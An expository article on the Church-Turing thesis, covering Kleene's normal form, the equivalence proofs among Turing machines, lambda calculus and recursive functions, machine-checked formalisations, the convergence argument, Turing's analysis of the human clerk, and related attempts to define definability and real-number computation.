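For the input 3, the machine starts on the last of four strokes. The three strokes to the left read 111, which is 7 in binary, so the code is 2⁷ × 3¹ × 5⁰ × 7¹ = 2,688. The complete runs for the inputs 3 and 0 are:

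| Input | Steps taken | Left | Scanned | Right | State | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,176 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 49 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 343 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A move to the left divides the left part by 2. When the machine leaves its first square, 7 divided by 2 gives 3, the new left part, and the remainder 1 is the newly scanned symbol. The new right part is twice the old one plus the symbol the machine has just written. For a move to the right, the two parts swap roles.

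The function "next", which takes the code of a configuration to the code of the following one, therefore has to extract exponents, check which line of the table applies, halve or double some numbers and put the code together again. All these operations are primitive recursive, and the table has finitely many lines, so "next" is primitive recursive for any machine. If "next" leaves the codes of stopped configurations unchanged, the configuration after t steps is also a primitive recursive function:

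conf(x, 0) = 2^(2ˣ − 1) × 3 × 7
conf(x, t + 1) = next(conf(x, t))

The first equation codes the starting position, in which the machine scans a stroke with x more to its left. Only the number of steps is still missing, and a search finds it:

pred(x) = out(conf(x, μt state(conf(x, t))))

Here "state" extracts the exponent of 7, so the search ends at the first t for which the machine has stopped (t = 2 for input 3, and t = 3 for input 0). The function "out" counts the strokes on the tape and subtracts 1. If a machine never stops on some input, the search never ends, and the function it computes has no value at that input. This step completes the proof that the three definitions are equivalent.

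### Kleene's normal form

The formula for the predecessor contains a single search, and the same pattern fits every machine. Kleene's normal form theorem makes this exact. There are two fixed primitive recursive functions, U and T, such that for every partial recursive function φ of one input there is a number e with

φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

The number e codes the instructions, for example the table of a Turing machine, and y codes a whole run, from the starting configuration to the last. For the run that computes the predecessor of 3, y is 2²⁶⁸⁸ × 3¹¹⁷⁶ × 5²⁴, a number of 1,388 digits. T(e, x, y) is 0 if y codes a correct run of machine e on input x that ends with the machine stopped, and 1 otherwise. Checking this requires no open-ended search, because y already contains every configuration and one only has to confirm that each follows from the one before. U reads the answer from the last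 configuration.

By this theorem, a single search is always enough, even if a function's definition uses many searches, one inside another. The formula also gives a universal function: if e is treated as an input along with x, the right-hand side is a partial recursive function of two inputs that computes every partial recursive function of one input, as Turing's universal machine does with a coded table.

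Kleene's original theorem was about Gödel's equations instead of machines, so e codes a system of equations and y codes a derivation of a value from them. It follows that every general recursive function can be defined by primitive recursion and search. Soare notes that Kleene had proved the theorem and told Gödel about it before November 1935.

### Who proved which link

Historically, the proofs came in a different order. Church and Kleene first showed, in papers of 1936, that the recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. Turing then linked his machines directly to the lambda calculus, in both directions, in an appendix he added to his own paper that year. He left out the proof that the function taking each configuration's number to the next configuration's number is lambda-definable.

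The circle described above is close to the one in Turing's *Computability and λ-definability* (1937). Turing proved that every lambda-definable function is computable by a Turing machine and that every function computable by a Turing machine is general recursive. To complete the circle, he relied on Kleene's proof that every general recursive function is lambda-definable.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, finds that the theorems in these papers, as stated, do not quite combine into a proof of equivalence. Turing's theorems cover only total functions, because his machines print all the values in turn. Kleene's theorem uses shifted numerals, where the numeral for 1 stands for 0. Turing also wrote that he was not attempting a formal proof that his term-rewriting machine worked. Such a proof would need a formal definition of substitution, and he thought the best definition might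 be in terms of machines. Seiller does not doubt the equivalence, and the gaps can be repaired by routine methods.

### Later definitions

Proving a new definition equivalent to the existing ones takes only two translations, one from any existing definition to the new one and one from the new one back to any existing definition. Post's normal systems, published in 1943, transform strings of symbols by rules of the form "if the string begins with g, delete g and write h at the end". In the early 1950s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov described algorithms as ordered lists of replacements. Each step uses the first replacement on the list that fits anywhere in the string, at the leftmost place where it fits.

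Marvin Minsky and Joachim Lambek introduced register machines in 1961. A register machine has a few registers, each holding a natural number of any size. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a register, and another subtracts 1, or jumps to a different instruction if the register holds 0. A single subtraction therefore computes a number's predecessor. *Aspects of categorical recursion theory* (2020) describes these machines as particularly influential in teaching because Turing machines are so much more intricate.

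A program in John Conway's FRACTRAN is a list of fractions. The worker repeatedly multiplies a number by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, and stops when none does. The one-fraction program 3/2 does addition. To add 2 and 3, the worker starts with 2² × 3³ = 108, which becomes 162 and then 243, or 3⁵, where the exponent is the sum. With more fractions, FRACTRAN can compute every recursive function.

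### Functions on numbers and operations on symbols

All these theorems concern functions on the natural numbers. *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis* (Jay and Vergara, 2014) shows what goes wrong if one forgets this, using a faulty argument built from statements in Kleene's 1952 textbook. Its premises are that a Turing machine can compute every function one would naturally regard as computable, and that the Turing-computable functions are the lambda-definable ones. One can compute whether two lambda terms in normal form, without free variables, are identical by comparing them symbol by symbol. It would follow that some lambda term makes this comparison, but no such term exists.

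This is because a term can apply its inputs to other terms but cannot inspect how they are written. Jay and Vergara illustrate this in combinatory logic, a close relative of the lambda calculus that has two operators and no variables. Kxy reduces to x, and Sxyz reduces to xz(yz). The expressions SKK and SKS are different, and neither can be simplified further. But SKKx reduces to Kx(Kx) and then to x, while SKSx reduces to Kx(Sx) and then to x. SKK and SKS both return their input unchanged, and no expression made from S and K can distinguish them.

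Recursive functions can still simulate operations on terms if each term is given a code number, and the lambda calculus can simulate recursive functions with Church's numerals. Jay and Vergara argue that such mutual simulation is weaker than equivalence. Coding a term as a number and then writing that number as a numeral turns the term into the numeral for its own code. For equivalence, they require each system to compute its own round trip of this kind. The recursive functions can do so, but the lambda calculus can't, because a term that computed the round trip would let it compare any two terms by comparing their numerals, which it is unable to do. A newer system, the SF-calculus, passes the test by replacing K with an operator that can take certain expressions apart.

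The argument does not affect the theorem about numbers, as Jay and Vergara agree. It also matters less when terms are given as codes. Norrish constructs a lambda term that takes the code of any term and an input, and computes what that term would compute on that input. The calculus lacks only a way to turn a term into its code, which a clerk can do by rote because he can see the written term.

### Dependence on coding

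Coding raises a problem because a contrived code can contain the answer to an uncomputable question. Carneiro (2018), *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, gives the example of a numbering that assigns even numbers to the Turing machines that halt and odd numbers to the rest. Such a numbering exists because there are infinitely many machines of each kind and one can list all machines. It makes the halting problem trivial, since one only has to check whether a machine's number is even. But nobody could work out that number without first finding out whether the machine halts.

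*Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several such tricks, some in coding the input and some in coding the output. It concludes that the definition of a computable function needs some way to exclude them. The natural rule is to allow only computable codings, but then the definition of "computable" seems to depend on a prior notion of computability. Critics have called Turing's analysis circular for this reason. *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2010) defends the analysis against this charge.

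A partial solution starts from the fact that Turing machines operate on strings of symbols, so we can define what they do without mentioning numbers. *On the relation between representations and computability* (2017) makes a similar point, that results about Turing machines are absolute only for functions on tapes. Numbers enter when somebody chooses numerals for them. In 1982 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposed a test for acceptable numerals, which implies that a machine must be able to turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. A machine that can do this can translate strokes into the new numerals by counting up from 0, and translate a numeral back into strokes by counting until it reaches that numeral. The same functions are then computable in both notations.

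The contrived codes fail this test. Suppose the numeral for n ends in 0 if machine number n (in an ordinary numbering) halts and in 1 if it does not. A machine that could count in these numerals could translate n strokes into the new notation and read the last digit, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no machine can count in them. The test still relies on the informal notion to judge that a person can add 1 by rote, but this assumes much less than a general theory of which codings are computable.

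### Machine-checked proofs

Textbook proofs of the equivalence leave many details to the reader. Logicians have since checked the equivalence with proof assistants, programs that verify every inference in a formal proof. Norrish used the assistant HOL4 to prove that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions have the same power. To avoid renaming variables, he replaced each variable with the number of lambdas between it and the lambda that binds it, so that λx.λy.xy becomes λλ 1 0.

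Carneiro's proofs, written for the proof assistant Lean, take about 3,300 lines. They start from the partial recursive functions and include a version of Kleene's theorem. Carneiro defines an evaluator that stops when it exceeds a fixed budget, instead of coding a whole run as a number. The evaluator is primitive recursive, and a search for a large enough budget completes the evaluation.

Formal proof also exposes steps that are easy to overlook. One is defining a function that equals f(a) if n is 0 and g(a) otherwise. The obvious definition by primitive recursion calculates f(a) first, so it never returns g(a) if f(a) has no value. Carneiro instead chooses between the codes of f and g, which always gives a result, and then runs only the chosen code with the universal function. A 2020 file, cited in *Monodromy Computation Model* (2026), added the link to Turing machines to the Lean project's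 shared library.

The most extensive chain of translations is in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq* (2020) contains a verified compiler from recursive functions to register machines. Forster (2021), in *Computability in Constructive Type Theory*, simulates a version of the lambda calculus on Turing machines, simple Turing machines on stack machines, stack machines on register machines, and register machines in FRACTRAN. The chain continues from FRACTRAN to Diophantine equations, the subject of Hilbert's tenth problem. According to *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), five proof assistants now have formal treatments of Turing machines.

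### The cost in time

The equivalence theorems place no limit on how much longer a calculation may take after translation. The computer scientists Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas proposed a stronger condition, the invariance thesis, that reasonable models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time (t steps become at most something like t² or t³) and a constant-factor increase in memory. This condition excludes some models that compute all the recursive functions, such as a register machine that can only add or subtract 1. That machine needs a billion instructions to count to a billion, a number that a Turing machine can write in ten digits.

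For a long time it was unclear whether the lambda calculus meets this condition. The natural measure of time is the number of substitutions, but a few substitutions can produce an enormous term. The term λx.xx doubles its input, so applying it n times to y, starting with the innermost application, takes n substitutions and leaves 2ⁿ copies of y. A Turing machine that writes out the result needs exponentially many steps.

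Dal Lago and Martini (2005), in *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus*, avoided the problem by weighting each step by how much it lengthens the term. They proved that under this measure, Turing machines and the call-by-value calculus, which evaluates inputs before substituting them, simulate each other in polynomial time. Accattoli and Dal Lago (2014), in *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed*, called it "embarrassing" that nobody knew whether the full calculus was reasonable. They proved that the number of leftmost substitutions is a reasonable measure for it, because a machine can store a repeated part once and refer to it instead of copying it.

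Later results extend this to other strategies. *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time* (Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab, 2021) covers call-by-value calculation that also simplifies function bodies. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (Forster, Kunze and Roth, 2019) covers both time and memory for call-by-value calculation that leaves function bodies unchanged.

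As a result, the lambda calculus and Turing machines can solve the same problems in polynomial time, as well as compute the same functions. Finer distinctions, such as which problems take time proportional to the length of the input, still depend on the model. The recursive functions have no comparable result because, as Seiller points out, a recursive definition specifies a function without fixing how to calculate it. Kleene's normal form could not be used literally in practice, because finding the predecessor of 3 would require testing every number in turn up to one with 1,388 digits.

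## What the agreement shows and what Turing's analysis adds

The equivalence theorems relate formal definitions only to one another, so they cannot prove that every function a clerk could calculate with pencil and paper is recursive. Many logicians have still taken the agreement as strong evidence for this claim. Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's only doctoral student, called this reasoning the argument by confluence.

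### The argument from convergence

The earliest published version is from 1936. Church wrote that the equivalence of two "widely different" and, in his opinion, "equally natural" definitions (lambda-definability and recursiveness) added to the strength of his other reasons. In a textbook of 1952, Kleene extended the list to Turing machines, Post's systems and others. He called the agreement "a strong indication that this class is fundamental", a remark quoted by Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

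1. Several logicians each gave a natural definition of effective calculability.
2. They started from very different ideas and did not copy one another.
3. Their definitions all describe the same class of functions.
4. When definitions reached in this way agree, the likeliest reason is that they are all correct.

The conclusion drawn from the agreement is that the class of functions the definitions share contains every effectively calculable function. Kleene more cautiously calls the class fundamental, which it could be without being the one people were trying to define.

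Kleene also cited evidence other than convergence. Every effectively calculable function that anyone had checked had turned out to be recursive, and every known operation for making new calculable functions from old ones had a counterpart for recursive functions. Attempts to get outside the class had led either back into it or to functions that nobody knew how to calculate. Kleene gave less weight to the agreement between close variants of a single definition, such as the different versions of the lambda calculus, presumably because a small change of detail is unlikely to change the class. Turing had also collected evidence from particular cases, proving that π, e, the real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and the real zeros of the Bessel functions are all computable.

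The agreement between the definitions is a theorem, but the argument's other premises are open to question, partly because only some of the logicians set out to define calculability. Church designed the lambda calculus as part of a logic, and only later came the idea that it might capture the calculable functions. Gödel wanted the most general form of recursion. Turing and Post did aim to define what a person can do by rote. This history probably helps the argument more than it harms it, because nobody built the lambda calculus to match a class of functions chosen in advance, so its success can't be explained by design.

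### How independent the definitions were

The logicians worked less independently than the list of definitions suggests. Church, Kleene and Rosser formed a single group at Princeton, and Kleene worked on both of the definitions whose equivalence Church cited. Kleene was also in town when Gödel gave his lectures there, and recalled in a Princeton University oral history that he had come back on 7 February 1934. But Gödel's definition originated outside that group, in his own work of 1931 and Herbrand's letter.

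Turing worked apart from this group until his paper was almost ready, but he shared its background. He learned about the Entscheidungsproblem from the lectures of Newman, who had heard Hilbert speak in Bologna in 1928 and recommended Hilbert's books to his students. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newman later remembered telling the class that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and perhaps also that a machine could do it. So Turing and the Princeton group were answering the same question, which Hilbert had made famous. This doesn't weaken the argument, which requires them to have reached the same target in different ways. Their methods did differ, since substituting terms for variables has little in common with erasing strokes on a tape.

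Post's work is the best evidence that the definitions arose independently, because he arrived at the same class of functions about a decade before Church. He knew of the Princeton work by 1936, but he had already devised string-rewriting systems in the early 1920s, including one that he later said corresponded to Turing's universal machine. He had also argued that the decision problem for these systems is unsolvable. He described this work in an account written in about 1941 and first published in 1965.

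Later definitions add less evidence because Markov and the inventors of register machines knew which class of functions their definitions should produce. Logicians would have dismissed a system that computed less as too weak, and one that computed more as not really effective. The often-noted agreement among all attempts therefore depends partly on what people accept as an attempt. There were probably three or four separate starting points, rather than dozens.

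### Could they all be wrong in the same way?

Equivalence by itself shows only that the definitions are all correct or all incorrect. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" In 1990 Elliott Mendelson more mildly called the argument from equivalence "not conclusive", because the equivalent notions might define something related to effective computability but not identical with it. The primitive recursive functions are a precedent, since they form a natural class with several equivalent definitions but leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

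Some invented numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose that each definition has an even chance of being correct, and that an incorrect one is equally likely to pick out any of ten wrong classes. Two independent definitions are both correct with probability 1/4, and agree on a wrong class with probability 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/40. If they agree, the odds that they are correct are ten to one. A third independent definition that agrees with them raises the odds to a hundred to one. Kreisel asked what rules out a blind spot shared by all logicians. If it made every incorrect definition pick out the same wrong class, the odds would stay even, however many definitions agreed.

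The class of functions that the definitions pick out cannot be too large, because a clerk can follow any Turing machine's table by rote. Mendelson considered this argument as clear a proof as any he had seen in mathematics, even though it involves an informal notion. Any error the definitions share would therefore have to be the omission of something a clerk can do by rote.

Tossing a coin is one candidate, since it takes no ingenuity and none of the original definitions allows for it. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro asked whether a machine that tosses coins could compute anything new. Suppose a machine using one endless series of tosses has some chance, however small, of giving the right value of a function for every input. By a theorem of measure theory, some finite run of tosses raises that chance above one half. An ordinary machine can start from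 that run, try the possible continuations side by side, and return the first value on which more than half of them agree. More than half give the right value, so the machine never returns a wrong one. The function was therefore computable without a coin. Chen uses the term "counterexample resistance" for this kind of evidence, in which people add something that ought to make the definition stronger and the class of computable functions stays the same.

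Results like this make a blind spot less likely, but logicians can only test additions they have thought of. Gandy warned that some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". Ruling that out requires a direct analysis, an argument that starts from what a person does when calculating and shows that nothing is missing.

### Gödel's change of mind

Gödel wanted an argument of this kind from the start. On 29 November 1935 Church wrote to Kleene that Gödel had found the proposal to define effective calculability as lambda-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory". *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen 2026) recounts that Church had replied with a challenge: if Gödel would propose any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, Church would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. Gödel himself wanted to leave effective calculability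 undefined, state axioms embodying its generally accepted properties, and "do something on that basis".

Church won the challenge by proving with Kleene that Gödel's general recursive functions are all lambda-definable. But this did not persuade Gödel, who later said that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his concept of recursion covered all possible recursions. A proof that two definitions coincide doesn't help someone who suspects that both are too narrow.

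Kleene believed that Gödel accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's formulation. Gödel then called Turing's analysis "correct" and "beyond any doubt", and said that Turing had brought logicians "to the right perspective". In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church also granted that Turing's definition had the advantage of making its match with the ordinary notion "evident immediately".

Convergence did matter to Gödel afterwards. In a 1946 lecture, he said that Turing's computability was important largely because it was absolute, meaning that its definition does not depend on the formal system chosen, whereas definitions of provability do. He seems to have valued the agreement as a property of a concept he already believed was the right one.

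### Turing's human calculator

Turing considered a person computing on paper and asked which features of the activity are essential. People also eat and breathe while they calculate, but that makes no difference to the result. The features that he kept amount to a set of limits:

- The paper is divided into squares with one symbol in each, and there are finitely many kinds of symbol.
- The person can take in at most some fixed number of squares, B, at a glance.
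- To see more, the person looks at new squares, each within a fixed distance, L, of a square already in view.
- The person's work breaks down into elementary steps. Each step changes at most one symbol, in a square that the person is looking at.
- Only finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account.
- The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step and the next state of mind.

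Turing argued that the number of symbols must be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. To illustrate the limit on what a person can see at once, he compared two numerals made up entirely of nines, one with fifteen digits and the other with sixteen. Nobody can tell at a glance whether they are the same, so one has to tick off the digits. These limits apply only to a single step, and a calculation may use as much paper and as many steps as it needs.

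Adding 27 and 15 on squared paper shows how these limits lead to a machine. The clerk works from right to left, looking at the two digits in each column and remembering whether there is a carry. With two states of mind and a hundred pairs of digits, the clerk needs a table of 200 lines, plus a few for blank squares at the end. For 7 and 5 with no carry, the clerk writes 2, moves one column to the left and enters the state "carry". For 2 and 1 with a carry, the clerk writes 4, which makes the answer 42. In general, a clerk who has n states of mind, uses s kinds of symbol and sees at most B squares at once can face at most n × s^B different situations, and a finite table can list what to do in each.

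Such a table already describes a machine, but one that reads several squares at once and can jump several squares at a time. An ordinary Turing machine reads and moves only one square at a time, so it needs extra states to do the same work. For the addition, we can put the two digits of each column next to each other on the tape, followed by a space for the answer. The machine reads the upper digit and enters a state that records both that digit and the carry, which takes 2 × 10 states. It then moves one square and reads the lower digit, which gives it all the information the clerk had. It replaces a jump of L squares with L single moves. An ordinary Turing machine can therefore do whatever the clerk can do within the limits.

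Turing barely defended replacing a sheet of paper with a tape. He thought readers would agree that the two dimensions are not essential. Gandy complained that Turing argued this "much too briefly", because squares that touch on a sheet may be far apart on a tape. A machine can go back and forth between them, using marks to find its way, but that needs an argument. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich raise the same question about more elaborate ways people might arrange data in a calculation.

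Turing's argument requires only that the clerk have finitely many states of mind and that each lead to a definite response. A finite table can then record the responses, even though a human mind may be much richer than a list of machine states. Turing also showed how to do without states of mind. The clerk could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to go on, from which anyone could carry out one step and write the next note. The latest note and the symbols on the paper then determine everything that follows.

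Gödel praised Turing's analysis but objected in 1972 that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow towards infinity. This would be a good objection to a theory of everything mathematicians can do, but it has less force against an account of rote work, because a clerk who needs a new insight halfway through is no longer following an effective method. It also raises the question of where Turing's limits on the clerk come from. If they describe human eyes and memory, psychologists could in principle find that he was wrong about them. His argument is safer if the limits are part of the idea of following fixed rules, but someone still has to show that they are.

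Turing's analysis also makes clear that the convergence was about calculation by people. The computer scientist Allen Newell cited the equivalence theorems as evidence about all possible machines, a step that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably fallacious. A machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could write down 0, simulate a Turing machine, and change the 0 to 1 if that machine stopped. After two minutes, it would have solved the halting problem for that machine. Perhaps nobody could ever build such a device, but even if someone did, it would not be a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, because no human clerk could work that way.

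### The gap in Church's argument

Church's 1936 paper also contained a direct argument, which Gandy called the "step-by-step" argument. Church supposed that to calculate F(m) is to prove an equation of the form F(m) = n in some system of logic whose axioms can be listed and whose rules are effectively calculable operations. One can then go through all the proofs in order until one ends in the required equation. If the rules are recursive, this search is recursive, and so is F.

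Church's argument needed the rules to be recursive, but he had required only that they be effectively calculable, and he had still to show that every effectively calculable operation is recursive. He wrote that he would "interpret this to mean" that the rules were recursive, and gave examples of systems in which they are. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg, who has studied this history closely, calls this step the "stumbling block" and the reasoning "semi-circular". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that "semi-circular" is too harsh, since Church never appealed to his thesis at this point, but agrees that he gave the step too little support. Because the argument assumes the thesis for single steps, it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the thesis.

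Turing's limits fill this gap. If a step depends on at most B symbols and a state, and changes one symbol according to a finite table, then we can show that the step is recursive without assuming the thesis. The remaining question is whether every calculation by rote breaks down into such steps.

Turing's paper also has an argument like Church's, using Hilbert's version of first-order logic. The rules of this logic are so explicit that Turing could describe a machine that finds every provable formula. This step leaves no gap, but a reader may wonder why this particular logic should be able to express every calculation.

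### Proofs from axioms

Gödel's suggestion to Church amounted to a plan for proving the thesis. Around 2000, logicians still listed such a proof among the leading open problems of their field, and several have tried to give one.

Gandy (1980) wanted to cover machines that act in many places at once. In the Game of Life, for example, every cell on a grid turns on or off at the same moment, depending on its eight neighbours. A Turing machine cannot change all the cells in one step, but it can visit them one at a time and write the next pattern on a fresh stretch of tape. Gandy stated four principles for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices. The most important is that what happens in one place depends only on its immediate surroundings. He proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that obeys all four. He knew that some imaginable machines violate these principles, such as ones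 with rigid rods of any length or messengers of unlimited speed.

Sieg (2008) returned to the human calculator and restated Turing's limits as four axioms. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) were more general. Three of their axioms describe a calculation as a series of separate states, each of which determines the next. These are not enough, because a system that started with a complete list of the Turing machines that halt would satisfy them. A fourth axiom therefore allows only "undeniably computable" operations at the start. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that a system that starts with nothing more than basic arithmetic can compute only partial recursive functions. The word "undeniably" still relies on the informal notion of computability, but only for operations like adding 1.

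Saul Kripke (2013) developed the argument from logic. In his view a calculation is a kind of deduction. If the instructions are to put 2 in a storage location and then add 3 to it, it follows logically that the location ends up holding 5. His argument continues in three steps:

1. First-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument, and so those of any calculation. Kripke calls this assumption Hilbert's thesis.
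2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows validly in first-order logic has a formal proof.
3. A Turing machine can go through all formal proofs until it finds the one that gives the answer.

Only the opening step is not a theorem.

Each of these proofs shows that certain axioms imply the thesis, or something close to it, but nobody has proved that the axioms are true of effective calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as exchanging one unproved thesis for another, seemingly of the same nature. Turing would probably have agreed. He wrote in 1936 that all arguments for his thesis are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". In 1954 he said that the status of a closely related claim was "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda suited it better than proof.

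The objection is correct, but it understates what the proofs achieve. It is much easier to be confident about Turing's limits than about the thesis itself, because the limits concern a single step, such as whether a person can take in an unlimited number of symbols at a glance, while the thesis covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented. The proofs also start from different premises, so someone who thinks that a clerk could calculate a non-recursive function has to reject both a premise of Sieg's about bounded steps and one of Kripke's, such as the claim that first-order logic can express any calculation.

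### What mathematicians use the agreement for

Mathematicians often cite the agreement without arguing for the Church-Turing thesis at all. Chen distinguishes three practical uses.

One use of this agreement is to guide conjecture. If many definitions of computability have turned out equivalent, the next one probably will too. In 1936, Post expected his own formulation to be equivalent to the others before anyone had proved it. Chen admits that this reasoning is little more than ordinary induction.

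Another use, which Chen calls rigor assurance, is to justify informal proofs. In his computability textbook, André Nies says he will describe procedures in words and assume that a Turing machine program exists for each. Readers can trust this assumption because logicians have so much experience turning such descriptions into formal ones, and it doesn't depend on any claim about clerks. Logicians who study calculations with infinitely many steps write proofs the same way, although no clerk could carry out such a calculation and there is no obvious informal notion for their definitions to match.

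Coding invariance, Chen's term, is the assurance that a result does not come from an accident of representation. A case from quantum computing shows the danger. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined quantum Turing machines without restricting the numbers that govern their transitions. The digits of such a number can encode the answers to an uncomputable problem, and other researchers proved that these machines could decide sets that no Turing machine can. Their 1997 version, published by Bernstein and Vazirani, requires the numbers to be efficiently computable.

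Chen uses the distinction between rigor and coding to argue that both sides are right in a dispute over "proof by Church's thesis". Some authors regard the phrase as a grand name for leaving the details to the reader. Luca San Mauro replies that this misses a special feature of computability, that its results hold whichever formalism one uses. Chen thinks the first group is talking about rigor and San Mauro is talking about coding.

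A second part, which Chen's (2026) curriculum vitae still listed as a manuscript in progress in March 2026, is to cover agreement as evidence that a definition is correct, that a line of research is fruitful or that a concept is robust. The 2024 dissertation covers similar topics, with chapter sections on "joint-carving", "remarkable coincidence" and "counterexample resistance". It argues that agreement can be a good reason to study a class of objects even if nobody can name an informal idea that the class captures. Kleene's remark that the recursive functions are "fundamental" would still make sense on that view.

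### How the kinds of support fit together

Chen compares the agreement among definitions of computability to the evidence for atoms. By 1860, different methods of measuring atomic weights already gave matching results, but scientists went on arguing about whether atoms existed. Jean Perrin later collected thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Following the philosopher Penelope Maddy, Chen argues that a new type of evidence settled the matter, rather than just a longer list of matching results. Perrin tracked the irregular motion of tiny grains in a liquid and confirmed what Einstein had predicted from the collisions of molecules. In Chen's view, Turing's analysis played the same role for computability by showing what the other definitions had been agreeing about.

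The comparison fits Gödel's case well, though Turing had no experiments like Perrin's and only reflected on a familiar activity. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) give convergence a similar supporting role in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. They call the Cobham-Edmonds thesis an unusually successful replacement of an intuitive notion by an exact one, and write that the agreement of independent models strengthens the thesis.

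That support matters because Turing could have made a mistake. If his limits had ruled out something a clerk can do, at least one of the other definitions would probably have produced a larger class. Gödel's equations and Church's terms don't involve squares, glances or states of mind, so there is no reason an error about those would carry over to them. Turing's analysis answers Kreisel's concern about a systematic error as far as anyone has been able to. Such an error would require a step that a person can take by rote but that breaks one of Turing's limits, and nobody has yet described one. With the axioms, a critic who has such a step in mind can say exactly which axiom it violates.

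## Related concepts whose definitions agreed only partly or not at all

Gödel hoped that logicians could do for other concepts what Turing had done for computability. In his 1946 lecture, he called computability absolute and contrasted it with provability and definability, which logicians had defined "only relative to a given language". *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel's reception of Turing's model* (Kennedy, 2021) describes his search for absolute definitions of both. Other researchers have tried to define randomness, computation on real numbers and several other concepts related to computability, but their definitions agree only partly or not at all.

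### Definability and provability

Definability shows the difficulty Gödel faced, because no language can describe every ordinal. The ordinals continue the natural numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Each description in a language is a finite text, and there are far more ordinals than finite texts, so some ordinals have no description in the language. Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so there is a smallest ordinal without a description, α. The phrase "the smallest ordinal with no description in this language" describes α, so the phrase cannot belong to the language. A richer language can contain it, but then some larger ordinal is the smallest one that the richer language cannot describe.

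Provability has a similar problem. Anyone who accepts a system's axioms should also accept that they are consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding that consistency statement as an axiom gives a stronger system, which cannot prove its own consistency either. By contrast, applying the diagonal argument to the partial recursive functions does not produce a function outside that class, which Gödel called "a kind of miracle".

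Gödel still thought that absolute definitions might exist, and he suggested two for definability. One is the class of constructible sets, L. It is built in stages, one for each ordinal, and each stage adds every set definable in first-order logic by referring only to sets already present. The other allows definitions to mention any ordinals. The class HOD contains the sets that have such a definition and whose members, members of members and so on have one too. There is then no smallest undefinable ordinal, because every ordinal can be defined by mentioning itself. But no mind can name every ordinal, so this definition doesn't capture the "comprehensibility by our mind" that Gödel wanted.

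Kennedy (2013) proposed in *On formalism freeness* to study these classes by varying the logic, and she has since done so with Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen. They repeat the construction of L with another logic in place of first-order logic. Many logics still give L, including one with an extra symbol for "there are uncountably many". Second-order logic, which can also generalise over all properties, gives HOD, as John Myhill and Dana Scott had already proved. Third-order and fourth-order logic also give HOD, and a few logics give other classes. Definitions of definability therefore converge, but on at least two classes. The choice between them matters because the continuum hypothesis is true in L, while the usual axioms of set theory leave open whether it is true in HOD.

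For provability, Gödel proposed replacing the endless series of systems with axioms of infinity, which assert that larger and larger infinite sets exist. He thought it "not impossible" that the usual axioms plus some true axiom of this kind would decide every statement of set theory. This notion is very different from computability because it requires the added axiom to be true, and nobody has a mechanical way of telling which axioms of infinity are true, so nobody could check such proofs mechanically.

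### Computation on real numbers

Turing intended to treat functions of a real variable in a later paper but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never did. In *Computing over the Reals* (2008), Braverman and Cook write that no single model is accepted for computing such functions, and they compare the two main candidates.

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale published one of these definitions in 1989. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine has registers that hold real numbers exactly, even those with infinitely many digits. It adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in a single step, and can choose its next instruction by checking whether two numbers are equal or which is smaller.

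The other candidate goes back to Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Daniel Lacombe in 1955. Braverman and Cook call it the bit model, and Papayannopoulos (2021), in *Unrealistic models for realistic computations*, equates it with Type-2 Effectivity. In this model, the machine receives only approximations of a real number x. To compute f(x) with an error below 2⁻ⁿ, it determines how close an approximation it needs, obtains a fraction that close to x, and calculates its answer from the fraction.

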